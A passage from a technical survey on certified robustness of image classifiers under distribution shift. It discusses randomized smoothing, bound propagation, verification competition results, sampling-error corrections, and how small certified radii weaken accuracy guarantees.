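These radii can be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest misclassified input. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier and found a misclassified input within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the certified images, and within twice the radius for 53%. The attack found no such input for the rest, so their true distances remain unknown.

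The guarantee for g concerns the exact majority over all possible noise, but a deployed classifier takes a finite vote and abstains when the lead is unclear. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. An adversary can make abstention common by moving an input to just inside its certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the correct label keeps a clear lead. By the formula above, requiring that label to have a probability of 60% instead of 50% after the perturbation shortens every radius by about 0.25σ. This removes a large part of the small radii, on which the greedy bound depends.

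### What a second noise distribution adds

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, also measure how often f is right under a second noise distribution, such as the original noise restricted to short vectors. Fewer base classifiers are consistent with two measurements than with one, so the worst case among them is less severe. The radius no longer has a simple formula, so their program finds it by bisection, solving the worst-case problem at each step. It splits the 100,000 noisy copies equally between the two distributions.

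In theory the gain can be large. The provable ℓ2 radius grows with the square root of the number of pixels if f makes no errors on a fixed share of the shortest noise vectors and the noise comes from a suitable modified Gaussian family. In practice, sampling error removes most of that growth. On ImageNet, with one training method, certified accuracy rose from 13.7% to 18.7% at radius 2.0, but only from 57.1% to 58.4% at radius 0.25. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary Gaussian noise with strong training does as well or slightly better overall.

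The replication study *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2023) gives the figures separately for each noise level, so the greedy bound can use them. These are the original results for one CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25.

| Certified ℓ2 radius at least | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One noise distribution | 61.8% | 50.9% | 34.7% |
| Two noise distributions | 62.5% | 52.5% | 37.8% |

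For an order-1 shift of size 0.1, the greedy bound gives an accuracy of at least 36.3% from the first row and 37.6% from the second, before any allowance for sampling error. The replicated figures mostly differed from the originals by up to about two points, which is more than this 1.3-point gain.

### Bound propagation

Interval bound propagation, the simplest form of bound propagation, starts from the box of all inputs within ℓ∞ distance t of x and tracks only a lower and upper bound on each neuron's value. It certifies the box if the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score. This takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

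A network with one input and two labels shows where the interval method loses precision. Let the correct label's lead over the other be ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.6), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and count a tie as an error. At x = 1 the lead is 0.6, and the nearest input where the lead is zero is x = 0, so the distance to misclassification is 1. For inputs between 1 − t and 1 + t, the first term is at least 1 − t and the second is at most 0.4 + t. The interval method can therefore prove only that the lead is at least 0.6 − 2t, so it certifies the label only for t below 0.3. The bound is loose because it combines a low x in the first term with a high x in the second, although both terms take the same x.

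Linear bound propagation avoids this loss by keeping each neuron's bounds as straight-line functions of the input. In the example, it proves that the lead is at least 0.6 for t up to 0.4 and at least 1 − t beyond that, so it certifies every radius below 1. In larger networks, linear bounds are loose too, because a straight line only approximates a ReLU whose input may be positive or negative.

Either method returns only a yes or a "don't know" at the radius t.

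### From answers at a few radii to a curve

Suppose someone runs the verifier on the whole test set at radii t₁ < t₂ < … < t_K and finds proofs for shares c₁ ≥ c₂ ≥ … ≥ c_K of the inputs. Each input's certified radius is the largest radius with a proof, and the certified accuracy curve is a staircase with height c_k between t_{k−1} and t_k. The greedy bound at order 1 then reduces to

$$\text{accuracy under }Q\;\ge\;\max_{k}\;\frac{1}{t_k}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,(t_j-t_{j-1})-\varepsilon\Big),\qquad t_0=0$$

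With a single radius this is the single-threshold bound, c₁ − ε/t₁.

The ten-input example, with ε = 0.05 and the full greedy bound at 63.3%, shows what extra runs buy.

| Radii tested | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | 57.5% |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | 63.3% |

A second run at a smaller radius adds more here than one at a larger radius, because it shows that some of the inputs that failed at 0.2 still need a movement of at least 0.1. The bound then no longer has to assume that the adversary can get those inputs misclassified without moving them. Three runs at well-chosen radii recover the whole bound, and no further run could raise it.

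The best radii are unknown in practice, but bisection finds each input's radius without them. It starts with a largest radius T, tests T/2, and moves to the upper half of the range if the proof succeeds or the lower half if it fails. If a proof at one radius implies a proof at every smaller one, k runs find a radius less than T/2^k below the largest one the method could prove up to T. The area under the curve shrinks by at most the same amount, so the order-1 guarantee loses at most T/2^k divided by the greedy cut-off R. With T = 0.4 and R = 0.3, four runs per input limit the loss to 8.3 points and seven limit it to about one. Seven interval passes take little compute, but seven runs of a slow verifier may take a lot.

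### Complete verifiers and timeouts

When bound propagation is inconclusive, a complete verifier continues with branch and bound. If the bounds don't determine whether the input to some ReLU is positive or negative, the verifier splits the problem into those two cases. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds tighten. The verifier discards a case once the bounds prove it safe and splits the rest again, until no case remains or it finds a misclassified input. Each round of splits can double the number of cases, and the problem is NP-hard, so the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

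Given enough time, the verifier returns either a proof or a counterexample for every query, so bisection can find increasingly tight lower and upper bounds on the distance to misclassification. The greedy calculation then uses the lower bounds to guarantee a minimum accuracy, and the upper bounds to find a level to which some shift can reduce accuracy on the same test images.

A timeout leaves unknown whether the network is robust at the radius tested, so the input keeps the last radius that the verifier proved, or zero if it proved none. A quick run at a small radius is therefore worth doing before a long run at a large one, because an image that times out with no proved radius counts the same as one the network gets wrong.

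### Current performance

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests verifiers on shared problems and equal-cost hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results cover 13 tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

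The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with the coding agent Claude Code over two months, solved 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting, produced 544 proofs. That comparison understates what plain bound propagation can do, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed the images that it could already certify.

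The networks are small by current standards. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the time limit for them is 100 seconds per image. The vision transformers have about 70,000 parameters. One benchmark uses an ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change.

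Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, including one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. One wrong radius in a test set of 10,000 changes the greedy bound by at most 0.01 percentage points, because each input holds only 0.01% of the probability. A bug that affects many inputs could change the bound by much more.

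Even the small networks usually need special training, called certified training, before a verifier can prove much about them. It adds a term computed from the verifier's own bounds to the training loss. The six networks below were trained with MTL-IBP, which averages the loss on attacked images with the loss computed from interval bounds. Ladner and colleagues report the results of α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

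| Test images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

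The 2,994 timeouts alone would take about 35 days of computing if run one after another. They also make the networks harder to compare. The wide CIFAR-10 network is truly robust at 2/255 on between 60.28% and 74.61% of images, so it may be more robust than the standard network despite its lower certified accuracy.

Each row gives one point on a curve, which is enough for the single-threshold bound. For an order-1 shift of 0.5/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network trained for 2/255 keeps an accuracy of at least 66.04% − 25%, or 41.0%, while the one trained for 8/255 keeps at least 29.2%. For a shift of 1/255, the guarantees are 16.0% for the first network and 23.0% for the second. They are equal at a shift of about 0.8/255. At 0.5/255, further verification runs at radii below 2/255 could raise the first network's guarantee to 58.5% at most, because certified accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy.

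Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to judging training methods by a single configuration. They searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, and found that many published configurations were poorly tuned. They also found that recent progress was smaller than the literature suggested, especially at larger radii. MTL-IBP gave stronger certificates, while another method, SABR, generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high. For accuracy under shift, the best point on the trade-off depends on ε, as the crossing above shows.

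In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) first train a teacher network on attacked images. They then train a second network to match the teacher's predictions for clean images when it is given attacked versions of them, using an interval-bound term to keep the second network easy to verify. They report the best certified accuracy so far on several benchmarks, and up to 5.40 points more than a variant that matches the teacher's internal features instead.

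### Radii and shifts in different norms

The radii and the transport cost have to share a norm, but verifiers differ in the norm they use. Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives ℓ2 radii, while the competition's image benchmarks mostly use ℓ∞. For an image with d pixel values, any change δ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\;\le\;\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

An ℓ2 radius r therefore certifies an ℓ∞ radius of r/√d. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55. For ImageNet at the usual resolution, √d is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 certifies an ℓ∞ radius of about two thirds of one brightness step out of 255.

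On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Li and colleagues report a best certified accuracy of 18.7% at 1.75, compared with 35.49% for the network in the table that was trained and verified in ℓ∞.

An ℓ∞ radius r is also a valid ℓ2 radius r, so conversion in the other direction involves no factor. The resulting ℓ2 guarantee is still weak, because a radius of 8/255, about 0.031, lets one pixel value change by eight steps only if no other value changes.

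Dividing every radius by √d has the same effect on the greedy bound as multiplying ε by √d. The full factor applies to a shift that changes all pixels equally. Many real shifts concentrate on part of the image and would need a smaller factor. Measuring the shift in the verifier's norm avoids the worst-case factor. Similarly, a verifier that certifies a range of angles or colour gains needs a shift measured in those quantities, because its certificates don't cover shifts measured in pixels.

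### Certificates without radii

*Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratia and Weller, 2023) gives each input its own verification budget without computing any radius. Individual fairness requires a network to give similar outputs to similar people, such as two loan applicants who differ only in gender and in features correlated with it. A fairness metric defines who counts as similar, and the violation for a person x is the largest difference in output between x and anyone within distance δ. The paper aims to bound the average violation under every distribution within Wasserstein distance γ of the observed one.

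For one person, they enclose everyone within distance δ in a box and run interval bound propagation. The width of the output range is an upper bound V(x, δ) on the violation. If a shift moves the person by φ, everyone similar to the moved person is within δ + φ of the original, so V(x, δ + φ) still covers the violation. The certificate is the worst way of sharing the movement among n people:

$$\max_{\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n\ge 0}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}V(x_i,\delta+\varphi_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_i^{\,p}\le\gamma^p$$

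Here V grows gradually, so the adversary gains something from every small movement and no single radius summarises a person. If V instead jumped from 0 to 1 once φ reached a person's certified radius, this would be the knapsack problem behind the greedy bound.

The result is a valid certificate only if the solver finds the true maximum. Wicker and colleagues argue that it can because V increases with φ, which they say makes the problem quasi-convex and so reliably solvable. That inference looks doubtful, since a sum of increasing functions of separate variables need not be quasi-convex (√a + √b is a counterexample).

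The duality argument for the greedy bound avoids the problem. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum is at most λγ^p plus the average over people of the largest value of V(x_i, δ + φ) − λφ^p over φ, which leaves a separate one-dimensional search for each person. Because V never falls as φ rises, interval runs at a few values of φ are enough to bound each search safely. Between two neighbouring values, the bound uses V at the upper one and φ^p at the lower one. Beyond the last value, it can replace V with the largest possible output difference.

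In experiments on US census data, the networks had two layers of 256 neurons, with δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1. Without special training, the bound on the average violation was about 1 on all three prediction tasks, which is uninformative. Training against the bound lowered it to between 0.042 and 0.071, but accuracy fell by 4 to 9.5 points. For networks trained on data from California, γ was set from measured distances between states, for example 0.15 for predicting employment. The certified bounds stayed above the violations measured in other states, by a reasonable margin for networks trained with the bound. The bounds loosen as networks grow. They also loosen as γ grows, and for a small network the upper bound rose to almost ten times the lower bound as γ increased from 0.01 to 0.2.

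*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* also doesn't use radii. It bounds the risk under shift by the original risk plus the size of the shift times a verified Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input. This bound requires a Lipschitz loss, so it doesn't apply to plain right-or-wrong accuracy.

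## Sampling error and the size of a real shift

The greedy bound depends on the certified accuracy curve S of the data distribution P and a limit ε on the size of the shift. In practice nobody knows either exactly. The verifier has only a finite test set for estimating S, and no direct measurement of the Wasserstein size of a change in camera or season.

### From a test set to the whole distribution

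Suppose we draw n test examples independently from P, compute their certified radii, and let Ŝ(t) be the share with a radius of at least t. The images may have thousands of pixels, but the greedy bound uses each one only through its radius. The estimation problem is therefore one-dimensional. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed distribution of a single quantity can stray from the true one, at all values at once. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, proves the one-sided form for any chance of failure δ. Applied to the radii with their signs reversed, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

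$$S(t)\;\ge\;\hat S(t)-\Delta\quad\text{for all }t,\qquad \Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test examples and 99.9% confidence, Δ is 1.9 percentage points. With the 500 ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues certified, it is 8.3 points. Δ does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network.

Lowering the curve by Δ lowers the greedy bound by exactly Δ at every order p, whatever R is, a result derived here. At order 1, the area under the curve up to R shrinks by RΔ, and the formula divides that area by R. At order p, the weighted area shrinks by R^pΔ, and the formula divides it by R^p. If 10,000 test images had radii in the proportions of the ten-input example, the order-1 guarantee would drop from 63.3% to 61.5% and the order-2 guarantee from 76.25% to 74.4%.

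The inequality covers all radii at once, so the user may look at the curve before picking the best R. A user who fixes a single threshold in advance can use an ordinary confidence interval for a proportion, which is a little tighter. For the CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, that interval subtracts about 1.5 points instead of the inequality's 1.9.

A constant correction is also larger than necessary where the curve is close to 0% or 100%, since proportions near the extremes vary less from sample to sample. Reeve gives a second bound that adapts to the height of the curve but has an extra logarithmic factor. For 10,000 examples and 99.9% confidence, with the bound's tuning constant set to 1.1, the correction is 0.65 points where the observed curve is at 99%, 1.7 points at 90% and 2.7 points at 50%. It is smaller than the constant correction only where the curve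 is above about 88% or below about 15%, and few certified image classifiers reach the upper range.

All of this assumes that the user fixed the classifier and the verifier's settings before using the test set. Tuning on the test images breaks the independence that the inequality requires. Choosing among K finished classifiers is a milder problem and can be handled by replacing δ with δ/K. With four noise levels, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Cohen and colleagues, this raises the correction from 1.9 to 2.0 points.

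### Radii that may themselves be wrong

Radii from bound propagation are certain, barring bugs, while each radius from randomized smoothing has a probability of at most α, usually 0.1%, of being wrong. At that rate we should expect at most ten errors among 10,000 radii, but the overall guarantee does not need all 10,000 to be right at once.

It doesn't. Let r be the reported radius, which now depends on the random noise as well as on the example, and let m be the true distance to misclassification. If r is at least t, then either m is at least t too, or the radius is wrong. The second event has probability at most α for every example, so

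$$\Pr(r\ge t)\;\le\;\Pr(m\ge t)+\alpha\quad\text{for all }t$$

The true curve is never more than α below the curve of reported radii. If the program draws fresh noise for each image, the reported radii are independent draws from one distribution, so the inequality from the previous section applies to them. The order-1 guarantee then falls by Δ + α, which is about 2.0 percentage points for 10,000 images with α = 0.1%.

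Cohen and colleagues prove a related bound on the true certified accuracy at one radius on one fixed test set, where the only randomness is in the noise. For 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence, their formula subtracts about 0.24 percentage points from the measured accuracy. Of this, 0.1 accounts for α and the rest for the possibility that the noise produced more wrong certificates than average. In the argument above, Δ already covers that possibility.

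Requiring all 10,000 radii to be correct at once would mean setting α to one in ten million for each image. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, the resulting loss is tolerable. The radius shrinks by only about 1% if 80% of the copies get the correct label, and the maximum radius drops from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Avoiding this requirement matters more with only a few thousand copies per image, because the confidence limit is then much looser.

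### The alternative: a ball around the test set

Much of the literature on Wasserstein robustness instead handles sampling error by treating the test set as a distribution and drawing a Wasserstein ball around it large enough to contain P with high probability. Chen and colleagues list as one advantage of such balls that, with the right radius, they are confidence regions for the unknown distribution. If P lies within ρ of the test set and Q lies within ε of P, then Q lies within ε + ρ of the test set, so we could run the greedy calculation on the observed radii with this larger budget.

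The trouble is the size of ρ. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, restates the standard formula, in which the radius for N samples in m dimensions (m > 2) is

$$\rho=\Big(\frac{\ln(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\Big)^{1/m}$$

once N is large enough. Here β is the chance of error, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how heavy the tails of the data are. For CIFAR-10, m is 3,072. Going from 10,000 test images to a million would shrink this radius by 0.15%, and halving it would take 2^3072 times as many images.

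Guo notes that the rate can be pessimistic in high dimension because it ignores the geometry of the actual data, and natural images do fill only a small part of pixel space. Even so, ρ must be large for a ball around the test set to contain P. Turning P into the test set means moving every possible image onto one of the test images, so ρ is at least the average distance from a new image to its nearest match in the test set. Two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values differ by a tenth of the brightness range on average are at least 5.5 apart in ℓ2, while no radius from the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 can exceed 0.95. With ρ near 5.5, there would be no guarantee.

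Fixed labels make this problem worse. The class proportions of a random sample almost never match those of P exactly, and any mismatch makes the distance from the sample to P infinite.

The greedy bound doesn't need the ball to contain P, which would protect every function of the data when we care about only one. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius proportional to 1/√n exceeds the true average loss for every model in a given family at once, with high probability, even if the ball does not contain P. This result covers models trained on the same data, which the inequality for a single fixed classifier does not. But it assumes continuous losses, which excludes right-or-wrong accuracy, and its constants have explicit estimates only for linear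 models. For someone who already has a trained classifier and a clean test set, estimating the radius curve is simpler and gives a tighter bound.

### Knowing the size of a shift

More test data shrinks Δ but does not help determine ε. Kumar and colleagues needed known values of ε to plot undefended networks on the same axes as their certificates, and they obtained these values in two ways. Both use the fact that the average distance moved under any transport plan is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. Overestimating ε weakens the guarantee but never invalidates it.

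One way to know the size of a shift is to construct it. If we alter each image by a random amount drawn from a known distribution, the expected size of the alteration gives an upper bound on ε without any data. Kumar and colleagues do this with random colour changes. They also build an adversary that finds the nearest misclassified input for each image on which it can fool the model. If that input is within distance γ of the image, the adversary always uses it. If it is at a greater distance D, the adversary uses it with probability γ/D and otherwise leaves the image unchanged. Each image therefore moves by at most γ in expectation.

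The other way is to measure. They attack each test image, leave alone those that would need a movement above a threshold, and average the movements. Hoeffding's inequality then turns the observed average into an upper limit on the true one, with 99% confidence. For n movements that all lie between 0 and B, the limit is the observed average plus

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(100)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images the addition is 0.015B, where B is the cap on how far any one image can move. If B is 0.5, the addition is a negligible 0.008. If the only known cap is the largest possible ℓ2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images, about 55, the addition is 0.84, which is more than most certified budgets. The method therefore needs a small cap on individual movements that is known in advance.

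The same method of bounding ε works for some real changes. Suppose a hospital replaces its image compression software. It can run the same stored, already labeled scans through the old and new programs, measure the distance between each pair of outputs, and bound ε from those distances. The scans must be a random sample from the hospital's usual stream. The two chances of error add, so 99% confidence in ε and 99.9% in the curve give at least 98.9% in the guarantee. A camera change is harder to measure. Two photographs of one scene from slightly different positions can be far apart pixel by pixel even though they look alike, so misalignment may outweigh the difference between the cameras.

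### When there are no pairs

Usually there is one collection of images from before the change and an unrelated one from after it. The natural estimate of ε is the smallest average distance between partners that any matching of the two collections can achieve. *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* (2021) calls this the batch Wasserstein distance and distinguishes it from the true distance between the underlying distributions. The paper studies image generators trained with a loss that was meant to approximate the Wasserstein distance between generated and real images. It argues that the loss is not a meaningful approximation, partly because estimating the true distance would take so many samples.

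The batch distance is conservative on average: its mean over random samples is never below the true distance. But it can be far too large. If both collections come from the same source, the true distance is zero, while the batch distance is still the average gap between different but similar photographs. By the earlier arithmetic, that gap can be many times larger than any certified radius.

Lower bounds on ε are easy to estimate, but they can only show that a shift is too large for a certificate, not that it is small enough. The average brightness of each collection gives one such bound. Any transport plan has to make up the difference between the averages, and the smallest ℓ2 change that shifts an image's average brightness by a given amount changes every pixel equally. If the averages differ by b, ε is therefore at least b√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, a difference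 of one brightness step out of 255 means that ε is at least 0.22. A trained network can search for more revealing statistics than brightness, but each one still gives only a lower bound.

The label-preserving cost requires matching by class, which also requires labels for the new data. A user who has those labels can measure accuracy on the new data directly, without the certificate. The certificate is useful when the new data are unlabelled or do not exist yet, and in those cases ε must be based on knowledge of what causes the shift.

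A user who can't bound ε can still run the greedy calculation in reverse to find the largest ε at which a chosen accuracy is guaranteed. For the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25, accuracy of at least 25% is guaranteed, after both corrections, for ε up to 0.12. If the average brightness of incoming images drifts by more than 0.6 steps, that guarantee no longer applies. A smaller drift doesn't show whether it still does.

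### Common corruptions beside certified radii

The ℓ2 size of a corruption is the root mean square change per pixel value, times √d. For CIFAR-10, changing every value by 2/255 gives 0.4347, the figure that *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) uses to convert an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Random noise with a standard deviation of 2/255 has about the same size. The table lists sizes calculated this way alongside the order-1 greedy bound for two of the smoothed classifiers. The bounds use the certified accuracies that Cohen and colleagues report at radii 0.25 apart, and each guarantee includes the 2.0-point correction.

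| Average change per image | ε (ℓ2) | Guarantee, σ = 0.25 | Guarantee, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 77% (measured) | 66% (measured) |
| a quarter of a brightness step | 0.054 | 38.7% | 36.2% |
| half a step | 0.109 | 27.8% | 26.9% |
| one step | 0.217 | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| two steps | 0.435 | 0% | 0% |

The coarse spacing of the reported radii lowers the guarantees somewhat, but it doesn't explain the last row. Even the most favourable curves through the reported points would guarantee only about 10% accuracy there, the same as random guessing. The network that Ladner and colleagues verified at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 has a higher guarantee against a uniform change of one step, 21.1% after the correction for sampling.

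A small average can also come from rare, severe corruption. If fog changes 1% of the images by 25 steps each, the average is a quarter of a step. At that average, the accuracy guaranteed in the table is only 38.7%, but knowing that the other 99% of images are unchanged is enough to show, without a certificate, that accuracy falls by at most one percentage point. The greedy bound is useful only when many images change a little, or when the user knows the average change but not how it is distributed across images.

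Real corruptions are much larger than these sizes but do much less damage than the guarantees allow for. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) tests smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with corruptions at five levels of severity. For four baseline training methods, the average certified radius on the corrupted images lies between 0.27 and 0.49, equivalent to changing every pixel by one to two brightness steps. With plain Gaussian-noise training, accuracy falls nine points, from 68.6% at the mildest level to 59.6% at the most severe, even though the corruptions are easy to see. The certificates have to allow for a change in the worst direction for each image, and blur or noise seldom changes an image in that direction.

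## What happens when many inputs have small radii

The smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 in the last table certifies 77% of its test images, yet a change averaging a quarter of a brightness step lowers its guarantee to 38.7%. The coarse spacing of the reported radii explains part of that drop. The rest comes from images with small positive radii, which an adversary with a budget on the average change can push into error using very little of that budget.

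### The square-root law

Suppose that the certified radii have density f₀ just above zero, so that a share of about f₀t of all inputs has a positive radius below t. (The subscript distinguishes the density from the classifier f.) An adversary who moves every such input up to radius R makes a share f₀R fail and spends

$$\int_0^R r\,f_0\,dr=\frac{f_0R^2}{2}$$

of the order-1 budget. The budget runs out when this equals ε, so R = √(2ε/f₀), and the loss of accuracy is f₀R = √(2f₀ε). At order infinity only inputs with radii up to ε can fail, and the loss is f₀ε. With f₀ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee drops by 14 points at order 1 and by 1 point at order infinity.

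At order p, with r^p in place of r and ε^p in place of ε, the same calculation gives

$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;(p+1)^{\frac{1}{p+1}}\,(f_0\,\varepsilon)^{\frac{p}{p+1}}$$

| Order | Loss at f₀ε = 0.01 | Loss at f₀ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1 points | 1.41 points |
| 2 | 6.7 points | 0.31 points |
| 4 | 3.5 points | 0.09 points |
| Infinity | 1 point | 0.01 points |

At order 1, halving the loss requires cutting the shift to a quarter. Le and colleagues credit Yang and Gao with relating how a Wasserstein limit affects right-or-wrong accuracy to the density of data near the decision boundary.

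Published figures give a rough estimate of f₀. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) certify a CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25, trained on images with plain Gaussian noise. It has a certificate on 81.3% of images and a radius of at least 0.25 on 66.7%. That 14.6-point difference, divided by 0.25, gives an f₀ of about 0.58 per unit of ℓ2 distance. An order-1 shift of 0.01 then lowers the accuracy guarantee by about 10.8 points, and an order-infinity shift of the same size lowers it by 0.6.

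The law holds as long as the density stays roughly constant up to the cut-off R. It fails when few inputs have small positive radii. For example, if every certified input has a radius of at least 0.2, the loss is at most ε/0.2, which is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.01 and shrinks in proportion to ε. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve, also has almost no mass near zero. Bosman, Berger and colleagues used complete verifiers to estimate the distribution of the distance to misclassification across images, and for most networks trained on attacked images it was not log-normal. The computation required for complete verification limited their precision on CIFAR and traffic-sign networks, so the shape of the distribution very close to zero remains uncertain.

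The law is also a reason to distrust linear approximations of accuracy under small shifts. Bai and colleagues propose a fast estimate of accuracy under shift that falls in proportion to ε. Assuming that classes are separated well enough that a small shift rarely succeeds, they prove that the estimate is a lower bound up to an error that vanishes faster than ε. A network with a positive density of distances near zero cannot satisfy that assumption at any finite order, because its accuracy loss shrinks more slowly than ε. They acknowledge that the result is asymptotic. Even for per-image attacks, the estimate exceeded some networks' measured accuracy at 8/255.

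### Fragile models and weak proofs

The greedy bound treats a fragile input the same as an input whose radius is small only because it was badly verified. The difference matters most for inputs with radius zero, which count as failures at every ε, so the guarantee can never exceed the share of inputs with a positive radius.

Both causes appear in the wide CIFAR-10 network that Ladner and colleagues verified at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images. It found counterexamples for another 10.76% that the network labels correctly, so those images are not robust at this radius. For an order-1 shift of 0.5/255, the single-threshold bound is 35.3%, and it would be 49.6% if every timed-out image were robust. More computing time might recover those 14 points, but recovering the 10.76% would require a different network.

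With randomized smoothing, some zeros come from the choice of formula. The usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), uses only the probability p of the correct label and is zero when p is 1/2 or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares it with the original formula of Cohen and colleagues, which also uses the probability q of the runner-up:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(q)\big)$$

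Suppose the correct label gets 45% of the noisy votes and no other label gets more than 10%. The usual formula gives a radius of zero, while the original formula gives 0.58σ. Such cases are more common at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more labels. The original formula needs confidence limits on two probabilities, which makes the statistics harder.

Dividing every positive radius by c has the same effect on the bound as making the shift c times larger. This holds at every order p, because the constraint E[v(r/c)^p] ≤ ε^p is equivalent to E[v r^p] ≤ (cε)^p. In the worked example, halving the ten radii has the same effect as doubling ε from 0.05 to 0.1. That budget is just enough to move the five inputs with the smallest radii, so the bound drops from 63.3% to 50%.

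Certified radii rarely underestimate all the true distances by the same factor, but the rule still helps if we know a limit on that factor. If no true distance is more than c times its certified radius, the true worst-case accuracy at ε lies between the greedy bounds at ε and ε/c. With c = 2, the range for the ten inputs is 63.3% to 72.5%. Attacks can supply such a limit, but only for inputs on which they succeed. Cohen and colleagues found an error within twice the certified radius for about half of their certified images.

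Under the square-root law, underestimating every radius by a factor of c multiplies the order-1 loss by √c. Doubling every radius would therefore lower the 14.1-point loss to 10 points. A better verifier helps, but the guarantee stays low if a large share of inputs really does lie near the decision boundary.

### What the average certified radius measures

At order 1, ε limits the average distance the adversary can move the inputs. Making every input fail takes an average distance equal to the average certified radius, so a smaller ε leaves some inputs that cannot fail. The order-1 guarantee therefore reaches zero exactly when ε equals the average certified radius, which is 0.51 for the ten inputs. At order p, it reaches zero when ε equals the p-th root of the average of the radii's p-th powers.

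This makes the average a natural measure of how large a shift a certificate can cover at all, but it leaves the guarantee at smaller shifts mostly open. One limit does follow. Let s be the share of inputs with a certificate and a the average radius. An adversary can move the same fraction ε/a of every input at a total cost of ε, so the guarantee is at most

$$s\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\Big)$$

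The guarantee equals this limit when all the positive radii are the same, and spreading them out lowers it. For example, with an average radius of 0.5 and a shift of 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is 90% if every input has radius 0.5, 68.4% if the radii are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 45% if half the inputs have radius 1 and the other half radius 0.

Researchers have nonetheless used the average to compare training methods. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten tuned or redesigned the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on the average certified radius, although their results did not improve at every radius.

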